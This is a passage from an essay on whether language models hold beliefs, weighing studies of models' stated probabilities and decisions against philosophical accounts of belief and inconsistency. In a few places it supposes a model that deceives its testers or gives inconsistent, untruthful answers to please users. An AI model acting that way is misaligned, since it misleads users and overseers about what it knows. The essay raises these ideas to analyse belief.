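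Suppose that a model's threshold is 33.3% when the prompt states it but 50% when the prompt describes a bet, and that β is 4 in both cases. The equation then gives these probabilities:

| Latent belief | Recommends screening | Accepts the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 76% | 16% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 97% |

For the patient in the middle row, the model usually recommends screening and usually declines the bet. Its belief is 40% in both columns, and the answers differ only because the thresholds differ, but a tester counting contradictions would record a conflict. Framing effects in people may sometimes also come from a change in threshold rather than in belief.

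Under this explanation, a tester who can fit a new threshold to every question can explain away any constant bias. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test, in which the thresholds came from the prompts and all the questions shared one α and one β. They estimated α and β from two of the three ways of presenting the decision, or from two of the three domains, and predicted answers in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, with an R² of roughly 60% to 80%, but became much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

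### Whether the case description explains the agreement

The 16 answers have a common cause because every prompt contains the same description. Kidney disease is more common in older people, so a model could give it a higher probability, bet more on it and choose screening more often when the patient is older, even if the model used a different rule of thumb for each kind of answer.

If a different doctor answered each of the 16 prompts, the doctors' answers would also agree to some extent, and one number per patient might predict them well, even though no single doctor gave them all.

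A belief about a patient should depend on the patient's profile, so this dependence alone is no objection. It is unclear whether the model makes one assessment and uses it for every answer, or makes 16 assessments that happen to agree. Smolin and Wilder's checks narrow the possibilities but don't settle the question. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, which is evidence against the model using one assessment to state probabilities and an unrelated one to make decisions. Replacing the equation with a more flexible curve didn't improve them either.

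They also checked whether the decisions contained information about the truth that z lacked. For highly capable models, the average relative discrepancy was below 5%. However, they had estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking, which may have made the discrepancy look smaller.

Sixteen competent doctors could pass all these checks. A more telling test would be to infer z from GPT-5.6 Terra's stated probabilities and use it to predict GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions. If this predicted Luna's decisions as well as Luna's own stated probabilities did, the agreement would reflect what any capable reader finds in the description. If Luna's own probabilities predicted them better, especially in cases where the two models disagreed, Luna would seem to have its own assessment.

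The study also did not test paraphrase, negation or the reversal of learned facts. Its prompts supply the evidence and vary the decision, so a model could do well on them and still fail to name Valentina Tereshkova when asked for the first woman in space.

The equation could be extended to some of these tests. A yes-bias would raise α. A negated question should have a negative β, because a stronger belief in the claim should make "yes" less likely. A positive β on negated questions would suggest the model was ignoring the "not". Reversed questions are harder to include, because the model has to produce a name.

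*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) infers a hidden state from a model's answers about facts rather than about case descriptions. It assumes that a belief is either "structured" or "unstructured", and estimates the odds of each from whether the model gives the expected answers about a fact and its neighbours. For Tereshkova, the neighbours might include her nationality and the year of her flight. This would distinguish well-connected knowledge from an isolated phrase, but the score combines whether the model knows related facts with whether it believes this one.

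### Confidence that doesn't guide action

Other researchers have found a much weaker connection between what models say and what they do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then put them in three situations where that confidence should have affected their behaviour.

| Situation | What a consistent model would do | Result |
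|---|---|---|
| Betting on future events at market odds | Bet on the side that its own probability favours | Never did so more than 79% of the time |
| Answering trivia with a search tool available | Search more when less confident | Moderate correlation for most models, about zero for some |
| Hearing from a user that its answer is wrong | Give way more when less confident | Moderate correlation |

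GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. But their bets were far from random, because when Pal and colleagues asked for each bet under two different goals, the chosen sides correlated at about 0.9. The bets may therefore have followed something stable that the models' stated confidence didn't capture.

The models received the market's probability only when they bet, and might have revised their own in response. But moving part of the way towards the market can't explain a bet on the wrong side. For example, a model with an initial estimate of 70% that moved to 65% because the market was at 60% should still bet on "yes".

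A misunderstanding of betting could explain it. A model that is 70% sure of an event should bet against it if the market price implies 80%, because a "yes" bet is overpriced. A naive bettor would back the event because it will probably happen. A model that made this mistake would have a stable belief but a poor betting strategy. Pal and colleagues first checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so that check could not reveal this mistake.

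Pal and colleagues suggest that their methods of measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides action, or that a model may have no fixed internal confidence to measure. They think both explanations are probably true to some extent. How closely a model's confidence matched its rate of right answers (its calibration) hardly predicted whether the model acted on that confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which models whose stated confidence was informative kept answering even when the penalty for errors made it better to decline.

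Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a more careful design in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and found smaller gaps. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout 200 cases in each of four medical tasks, with five repetitions. Each model stated the probability of a medical condition in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or make no decision. They then tested whether the models met two requirements that any roughly rational agent should meet, whatever its preferences.

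One condition is that the stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of illness. If 45% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only 20% of those it clears, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Using the decision as well as the probability to predict illness reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama, but only about 5% to 6% for the other models.

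The other condition, monotonicity, is that choices should shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, six were borderline, and one (Llama on children with fever) violated it.

A model that fails the first condition may still have a belief, but its stated number doesn't fully express it. If a model's belief is 30% and its statements scatter between 25% and 35%, its decision will often give information about that belief that a single statement doesn't. This is a good reason to pool many answers, as Smolin and Wilder do. Passing would not prove much either, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random meets the first condition, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet both.

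### Probabilities that don't add up

A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent. In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a quantity would lie between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would lie between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would lie between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

Someone could profit from this inconsistency if the model traded at its own probabilities. They would sell the model a ticket for 81.67 cents that pays $1 if the quantity lies in the whole range, and buy tickets for the two halves from it for a total of 78.33 cents. The payouts always cancel, leaving a certain profit of 3.34 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book is impossible exactly when the stated probabilities fit some probability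 distribution, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this theorem to language models.

That example was particularly incoherent, so a model can fail this test over an error of about three percentage points, and few people could pass it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* also cautions that coherence is a property of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Newer models follow some rules better than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone when asked in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. On another test, where the probability should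 move steadily in one direction as some factor increases, all five models got the order wrong 28% to 33% of the time. The first error is famous, so the three models that avoided it may have learned about it in training.

Coherence also requires a model to update its probabilities correctly. Suppose it says that 10% of patients have a disease, that a test detects 90% of those who do, and that the test is wrongly positive for 20% of those who don't. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem gives

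P(disease) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

A model that then says 50% is incoherent. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured departures from this rule for several ways of giving a model evidence. With some, the models updated almost perfectly. With others, they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task itself than the near-perfect updates. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. In the example, if the true false positive rate were 10%, the incoherent model's answer of 50% would be correct.

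An incoherent answer can therefore reflect knowledge that the model's other stated probabilities don't. This is hard to reconcile with a single, fully consistent set of beliefs, but it doesn't suggest that the model believes nothing. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated more coherently.

Yamin and colleagues tested coherence and action on the same tasks. For coherence, they used a rule which, with smoking as an example, requires that

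P(ill) = P(ill if smoker) × P(smoker) + P(ill if non-smoker) × P(non-smoker)

The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well here. Similarly, a person may act sensibly on her sense of a risk even if she can't give percentages that add up.

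### Weights or conversation

A test that uses separate conversations assumes that the model holds the same belief in each one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Probabilities collected in different conversations often failed to sum to 1 or differed between equivalent events. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers.

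Smolin and Wilder investigated this with a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they did the following:

1. They asked the model to reason about how likely the unknown fact was, without requiring a number, and collected five separate pieces of reasoning.
2. They continued from each piece of reasoning five times, each time asking for a numerical probability.

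This gave 25 probabilities per case. Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning, and the shared reasoning accounted for about half of the variance within a case. For example, one piece of reasoning might lead to answers that average 20% and another to answers that average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points around each average.

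In a second version, they used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, so something stayed the same across conversations. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. The case description was identical in both conditions, so it can't explain that improvement. The shared reasoning can, but like the case description, it is text in the context window. If it includes a phrase like "the risk is low", all 16 answers may follow from that phrase.

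The results suggest that the weights and the case description set a range of likely opinions, and that the reasoning in a particular conversation then determines which one the model reaches. The opinion may also change within a conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context and found that their probabilities drifted at first, although their earlier answers gave them no new evidence.

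Two conflicting answers from separate conversations may therefore come from two different lines of reasoning. A tester could check this by comparing how often the answers to two wordings of a question conflict when both follow the same reasoning and when each follows different reasoning.

Whether a belief belongs to the model or only to one conversation may also depend on what the belief is about. A suspicion that a certain player is a werewolf can exist only in a conversation that contains the game's transcript. A belief that Tereshkova was the first woman in space would come from training, so it should be available in every conversation. Conflicting answers about her are therefore harder to blame on the reasoning in any one conversation.

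## How much inconsistency a believer may show

Whether a person or a model can give conflicting answers and still have a belief depends on what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in the philosophical sense, believing something doesn't require thinking about it. Adults believe that they have heads and that it is the 21st century, although they rarely consider either. These beliefs must be something that lasts when nobody is asking about them. Some philosophers hold that this is a readiness to act and speak in certain ways, and others that it is a stored record. A wrong answer is direct evidence that the readiness is missing, but the record could still be there.

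To compare the accounts, imagine a model that has read many sentences saying that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, always with his name first. A tester questions it in separate conversations and gets these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?", in ten wordings | *Abyssal Melodies* nine times, another title once |
| "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose *Abyssal Melodies*?" | Yes |
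| "Is it true that Uriah Hawthorne did not compose *Abyssal Melodies*?" | Yes |
| "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" | I don't know |
| The same question, with four names to choose from | Uriah Hawthorne |

The Hawthorne model also says "yes" to most negated questions on other topics, so it has a yes-bias.

### Belief as a way of predicting conduct

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain what it does. What goes on inside it doesn't matter directly. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known defenders of this view, disagree about how much inconsistency a believer may show.

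Davidson argued in 1973 that we can't work out what a stranger's words mean without assuming that most of his beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards. If a man points at the sky and says "cloud", but adds that clouds are made of wood, live underground and can be divided by three, we have no reason to think he has a belief about clouds. If nothing he said ever fitted together, we would have no reason to think he believed anything. But someone can contradict himself a few times and still have beliefs. Davidson later allowed that a person can believe a claim and also believe its negation, as long as she keeps them apart, but he thought nobody could believe both in a single thought.

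On Davidson's view, the Hawthorne model's two "yes" answers therefore matter less than its other answers about the same things. If it also says that Hawthorne is a person and that people can listen to *Abyssal Melodies*, an interpreter has enough agreement to make sense of the conflict between the two "yes" answers.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett counts something as a believer if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. We could also say that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything, because we already knew that lecterns stay put.

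In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett considered how much disorder a pattern can contain and still be there. He printed the same black bars with different amounts of random noise. With 1% noise the bars are obvious, and with 50% nothing is left of them. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every dot, such as "bars, except for these dots". If a share e of the dots is wrong at random, the shortest way to list the exceptions takes, on average,

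−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits per dot, compared with 1 bit per dot for the full list. This comes to 0.08 with 1% of the dots wrong, 0.47 with 10%, 0.81 with 25% and 1 with 50%. With yes/no answers in place of dots, a belief becomes gradually less useful for predicting the answers as the errors increase, and there is no point at which it suddenly disappears.

Errors that follow a rule take far fewer bits to describe. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers differ from what its supposed belief predicts. If the 20 are scattered at random, listing them takes about 72 bits. If they are exactly the answers to the negated questions, one short rule covers them all: the model answers "yes" to negated questions. By this measure, the Hawthorne model's yes-bias hardly weakens the case for a belief. It would remove the case only if a rule of answering "yes" predicted the other answers too, and it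 can't predict an answer that names a title.

Millière and Buckner describe a stronger view, from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that we already recognize models as answering questions and that answering makes no sense without beliefs. Inconsistency would then count against belief only if it was bad enough to make us stop calling the replies answers. Critics can object that this assumes what is in dispute, because whether a model's output is an answer in the sense that requires beliefs is as doubtful as whether the model has beliefs.

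Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, emphasize that for interpretationists beliefs and desires go together. A belief affects conduct only in combination with a desire. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that any two of belief, desire and action help us infer the third. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, and so infer its beliefs from what it does. But we are unsure of a model's goals, and in a plain conversation what it says also differs little from what it does.

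According to Goldstein and Levinstein, models that write and test software provide better evidence of belief because they make plans and revise them when a test fails. It seems natural to say that such a model believes the error is in a certain file, although its goals come from the user's instructions and it usually starts each session with no memory of the last. Fourteen answers about a composer are weaker evidence, because none of the Hawthorne model's goals depend on who wrote the piece.

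### Some inferences, some of the time

Christopher Cherniak objected in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that philosophers often require a consistency that no believer could achieve. A truth table that tests 138 independent beliefs for consistency has 2¹³⁸ lines. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe. But a creature that never drew any conclusion from its supposed beliefs wouldn't have beliefs. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are useful and feasible for it, and to sometimes remove inconsistencies that arise.

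Which inferences a believer can make depends partly on memory. Cherniak describes a man who knows that flames ignite petrol, has no wish to die, and holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He has all the beliefs he needs to recognise the danger but has not brought them to mind together. We would still say he believes that petrol burns.

A person who has the sentence "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" in mind can easily infer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. So can a capable model with the sentence in its context window, but the experiments on the reversal curse suggest that the inference may not be feasible when the model has to recall the fact from its weights. In that case, Cherniak's standard would excuse the model for answering "I don't know".

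The two "yes" answers are harder to assess, because the tester never showed them to the model together. If the Hawthorne model never gave up either of two conflicting answers on any topic, it would fail the requirement to remove some inconsistencies. Because the words "some" and "sometimes" leave the minimum vague, Cherniak's account can identify a clear failure but can't establish how much consistency is enough.

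### In-between cases

Eric Schwitzgebel identifies a belief with a cluster of dispositions that people regard as typical of someone who has it. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there when he wants one, say so if a guest asks, and be surprised to find none. People often have only part of such a cluster. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, repeat Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous judgements of individual people are systematically racist. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing, and on this view there is no further yes-or-no answer once we have described her dispositions.

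The Hawthorne model seems to be in between too. It is disposed to name the piece when asked about the man and to pick him from a list, but not to name him unprompted or to reject the claim that he didn't compose it. However, Schwitzgebel also allows that something can prevent a disposition from showing, as laryngitis prevents a man from telling his guest about the beer. The yes-bias might similarly prevent the model from rejecting the negated claim even though it is disposed to. A tester could find out by asking for a full sentence instead of "yes" or "no". If the model then writes that Hawthorne composed the piece, it had the disposition and is closer to believing than its first answers suggested.

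Schwitzgebel's cluster includes feelings, such as surprise, and there is no agreed way to test whether a model has any. A tester who requires them therefore can't reach a verdict on the Hawthorne model, however consistent its answers are. Leaving them out makes the standard more lenient than Schwitzgebel's.

Calling a case in-between can also leave out useful information. In an example from Elga and Rayo, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the reverse. Both could count as in-between cases of believing that the criminal had a beard, but they will make opposite choices at the next line-up. To predict those choices, we need to know which answer each witness gives in which situation.

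### A stored record

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that meaning, which plays the role of a belief in reasoning and action. This definition doesn't require representations to agree with one another, so a mind could store both a claim and its negation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, also treat beliefs as stored information. They argue that anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information has to ask how that information is organized, whether or not they call it "belief".

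This account allows the most inconsistency. On this view, the Hawthorne model's failure to name the composer doesn't show that it lacks the belief, because the record may exist but be hard to reach from that question. The multiple-choice answer is evidence that the record exists. The two "yes" answers might mean that the model has two conflicting records, or one record and a tendency to agree.

Representationalism is stricter about what happens inside the model. A representation that never affected anything would not be a belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether one counts as a belief if it doesn't steadily guide behaviour across different prompts. They still think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine a model's internal states in ways they can't examine a person's. Smith and colleagues prefer Dennett's approach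 because it is more liberal. They accept that an explicit representation may be sufficient for belief, but deny that it is necessary if attributing the belief lets us predict what the model does.

Neither side can settle the matter for the Hawthorne model by asking more questions of the same kind. A representationalist needs to know whether the same internal state contributes to both the correct title and the multiple-choice answer. If unrelated mechanisms produced the two answers, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of a single belief.

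### Lewis's map of Princeton

In 1982, David Lewis described three inconsistent beliefs he had once held about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He hadn't noticed the conflict because he never used all three beliefs at once. In some situations he relied on a fragment of his beliefs in which the street ran east–west, and in others on a fragment in which the railway ran north–south. Both fragments included the belief that the street and railway were parallel. As soon as he put the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran from north-east to south-west.

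Each of Lewis's fragments was consistent, but together they were not. Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, a person believes a claim if it follows from any one of her belief states. So she can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q" if no single state entails both.

Fragmentation may even be useful. Elga and Rayo cite Andy Egan's suggestion that any creature with senses like ours may need it, because our senses sometimes mislead us and often produce a belief before we can check it. In a fully unified mind, a single illusion would immediately affect all its other beliefs. Egan (2021) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that fragmentation makes better sense of people whose information guides some of their behaviour but not all of it. He adds that it is still unclear how to construct such models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer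 is rational.

Elga and Rayo's example closely resembles the reversal curse. Jack occasionally sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, he groans and says he knows this, but can't produce the name. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, hackers prized directories sorted by number because they could use them to look up a name from a number, even though the entries were the same as in ordinary directories. Jack likewise has the information but can retrieve it only when he is given the name.

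They describe a mind like Jack's with an "access table", which lists the information that a person can use in each kind of situation. For the Hawthorne model, it might look like this:

| Situation | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| The question names Hawthorne and asks what he composed | He composed *Abyssal Melodies* |
| The question names the piece and offers Hawthorne as an option | He composed *Abyssal Melodies* |
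| The question names only the piece | None |
| The question is negated | Unclear, because of the yes-bias |

On Stalnaker's definition, one row with the information would be enough for belief. Elga and Rayo reject this as too easy to meet. They suggest attributing a belief if the whole table predicts a large enough share of the dispositions that people associate with it, a view close to Schwitzgebel's. It is then reasonable to say that the Hawthorne model has the belief, with limited access to it. The case would be much weaker for a model that could only complete the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed".

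Their companion paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, replaces the entries in the table with probabilities. Each kind of situation has its own set, and the theory requires only local coherence. A tester could similarly calculate separate consistency scores for questions that name Hawthorne and questions that don't. High scores within each group but a low score across them would suggest fragments, while low scores everywhere would suggest disorder.

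### Whether fragments can excuse anything

One objection is that fragmentationists could attribute every contradiction to another fragment. Norby makes this objection more precise in *Against fragmentation*. Fragmentationists say that people act on a belief when the fragment that contains it is active. But according to Norby, "active" can only mean that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding behaviour. The theory then amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it, which is true but explains nothing.

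A fragmentationist could make the weaker claim that anyone who believes something will act on it in *some* circumstances. Norby replies that this requirement is too weak, because people also act on things they don't believe. Suppose a friend says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were to keep the conversation moving.

Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to anything in psychology. Different cues, such as a picture or the first letters of a word, bring out different memories even within one memory system. A picture of an octopus might remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not about spiders. The fragments would then not match the divisions psychologists have found. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* treats this as a dilemma for fragments and for the related idea of mental files, since both risk either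 explaining very little or conflicting with the evidence.

Elga and Rayo accept that their tables don't describe the mechanism, but reply that a good table's situations must be specific enough to predict what the person does and broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A table with a separate row for every question would only list the answers. Norby can still say that fragments are only a label for a pattern, but the reply answers the objection that fragments can excuse any inconsistency, because a random set of answers has no short table.

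For a model, a tester can turn this reply into an experiment:

1. Collect the model's answers to questions about many facts, and use half of the facts to sort the questions into a few groups. The groups must depend on something visible in the question, such as whether it contains a person's name.
2. Predict how the model will answer each group of questions about the remaining facts.
3. Repeat the test later with new wordings, to check that the groups are stable.

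The Hawthorne model's failure to name the composer would probably pass. If it also fails on other facts that it learned name-first, we can predict from the question alone when it will fail. But if nothing distinguishes the one wording that produced a wrong title from the other nine, giving that wording its own fragment only redescribes the error.

Even a stable and predictable fragment may not contain a belief. A model that a user has told to play a flat-earther may say throughout the conversation that the Earth is flat. Role-play should be easier to stop than a belief is to change. Smith and colleagues tested this with Google's model Gemini. When a prompt gave Gemini a role, such as a secret agent guarding documents, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. When a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make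 it say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was.

Gemini may instead have just been following its instructions more firmly. Smith and colleagues think this unlikely, because Gemini didn't persist with more implausible characters in the same way. The result supports Elga and Rayo's requirement that a belief should show in a wide enough range of dispositions, including how the model behaves once it has no reason to pretend.

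### Rational people with inconsistent beliefs

Some inconsistencies don't show that a person is irrational. In 1979, Saul Kripke described Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard wonderful things about a city called Londres and agrees with the sentence "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without realizing that London is Londres. He rejects "London is pretty" but still accepts "Londres est jolie".

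If sincere agreement with a sentence shows belief, and translation preserves what a sentence says, then Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Even a brilliant logician in his position could not discover the conflict by reasoning, because he does not know that Londres is London. Kripke showed that this can also happen within one language. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and wrongly assumes that they are different men. He agrees that "Paderewski had musical talent" when he thinks of the pianist, but disagrees with the same sentence when he thinks of the politician. Kripke offered no solution and took the puzzle to show that our ordinary ways of reporting beliefs break down in such cases.

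A model that calls London pretty in French and ugly in English might be in Pierre's position. But if it also translates "Londres" as "London", it has the information Pierre lacks, and a tester needs another explanation for the inconsistency. Pierre's situation doesn't explain the Hawthorne model's inconsistency either, because the questions use the same name and title throughout.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, shows that someone can be inconsistent *because* she is reasonable. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of her statements must be false. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she would be foolish not to expect an error. If the book makes 300 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that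 all are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The paradox depends on the number of claims. If n claims can't all be true together, at least one of them is false, so in any coherent set of probabilities

P(claim 1) + P(claim 2) + … + P(claim n) ≤ n − 1

All of them can therefore have a probability of (n − 1)/n, but not more.

| Claims that can't all be true | Highest probability that all of them can have |
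|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 50% |
| Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton | 66.7% |
| The author's 300 statements and her preface | 99.7% |

In the preface paradox, an author can be nearly certain of each claim in her book and still expect some of them to be false. Similarly, we would expect any careful but fallible believer to give several hundred answers that can't all be true, so finding this in a model is unsurprising. But nobody with coherent probabilities can be more than 50% sure of both a claim and its negation. A confident "yes" to both is much stronger evidence of a defect, so the preface paradox doesn't excuse the Hawthorne model.

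Some philosophers deny that a high probability is enough for belief, and so resist the conclusion that the author in the preface paradox has inconsistent beliefs. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, instead argues that we can keep the core of the requirement that beliefs be consistent if we stop treating a mind as one unified body of belief. A test that combined all of a model's answers into a single set would assume that the model's beliefs are unified in this way.

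### Whether coherence norms apply to models

Something can be irrational and still have beliefs, but only if norms of rationality apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues raise the objection that nobody should demand coherence from a model that learned from incoherent text. A model learns from the internet, which contains many contradictions, rather than from the world, which contains none. If half the texts say that a king died in battle and half say he died in bed, a model that accurately reflects them will support both claims.

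They reply that the objection holds only for models that have only been pretrained. Once developers also train a model to be truthful, incoherence prevents it from doing what it is supposed to do, because contradictory claims can't both be true. For degrees of belief, they apply a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998, using the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score is better.

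Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.9 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Compare this with 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1:

| Degrees of belief | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 | 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case, so a model that aims at the truth always has a reason to avoid incoherence. The simplest correction for yes-bias also gives 0.65 for "yes" rates of 90% and 60%, but it assumes that the model has a coherent belief that its answers distort. Hofweber and colleagues take the answers at face value and conclude that the beliefs themselves are incoherent.

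On their account, the Hawthorne model has a high degree of belief in both claims. They define each degree of belief separately, by how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", and say explicitly that the definition doesn't require a model to agree with a negation to the same extent as it rejects the original claim. A mismatch counts against the model's rationality but is no reason to deny that it has beliefs. This conflicts with Davidson's view that sufficiently widespread irrationality would leave us with no beliefs to criticize. Their definition also counts a bias towards "yes" as belief, which seems wrong if the model agrees with everything. It covers only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it can't distinguish what the model believes from what it is merely inclined to say.

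Hofweber and colleagues also point out that a model's incoherent answer might come from a failure to be rational or from success in learning incoherent text. To separate these, they recommend training models on text with a known amount of inconsistency. In early experiments, the models' probabilities reflected how incoherent the text was, which they take as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms have an effect. But a model that simply copied the patterns in its text would give the same result. The Hawthorne model is a cleaner case. Everything it read about him was consistent, so its "yes" to the negated question can't come from conflicting reports about who wrote the piece.

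### A different believer in every conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One of two possible replies they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. A model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another would be two agents, and the chess player would want to win and have no interest in poetry. Contradictory answers from different conversations would then be like a disagreement between two people.

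This reply creates a serious problem for anyone who wants to test for belief. Nine of the ten agents asked about Hawthorne gave the same title, and the obvious explanation is that they share a set of weights. Treating them as separate believers ignores the shared weights, which are the most important thing they have in common. The reply works better for beliefs that depend on a particular conversation, such as a belief about who is winning a game of chess. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, to one conversation or to a persona the model adopts.

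The other reply is that a model has stable beliefs but doesn't always say what it believes, perhaps because it has a constant goal of pleasing the user. Inconsistent answers would then be evidence of lying. A model with that goal should err toward the answer the user seems to prefer. This might explain why the Hawthorne model tends to say "yes", but not why it failed to name the composer, since an honest and correct answer would have pleased the user more. The reply explains some inconsistencies at most, and supporting it requires independent evidence of what the model believes.

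Smith and colleagues make the most general form of the complaint, that models' beliefs are "far more context dependent" than those of people or animals. In most of their examples, the prompt gives the model new information, such as the statement that it is Qwen. A person who read a letter saying that she was adopted might also change her beliefs about who she was. A model that changes its mind too easily in such cases is gullible, but gullible people still have beliefs. Rewording a question gives no reason to change one's mind, so a different answer to the reworded question is better evidence against belief. Smith and colleagues themselves say that questioning a model is often enough to find out what it believes in a given context, if its answers stay consistent under rephrasing.

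Context also matters if belief requires the ability to correct oneself. Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the believer could revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change while people use it, which seems to imply that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do revise their answers within a conversation, and that people often forget what they have learned too. On this view, the information in the weights might not be belief, but the states it produces during a conversation could be. Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful that models respond to evidence. They say it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model, so norms of coherence at a single time apply to models, but norms for updating beliefs don't yet apply.

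### Why no percentage can serve as the threshold

The Hawthorne model gave 14 answers, of which 11 were right, or 79%. If the tester had used 100 wordings of the first question instead of ten and the model had got 90% of them right, the overall score would have been 88%. If she had weighted the five kinds of question equally, it would have been 58%. With any threshold between 58% and 88%, the same model could count as a believer or not, depending on how many wordings the tester used and how she weighted the questions.

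The total also doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose another model gets 11 of the same 14 answers right. Its only errors are on three of the ten wordings, where it confidently names a different wrong piece each time.

| | Hawthorne model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Kind | One wrong title, one "yes" to a negated question, one "I don't know" | Three different wrong titles |
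| Predictable from the question | Two of the three | None |

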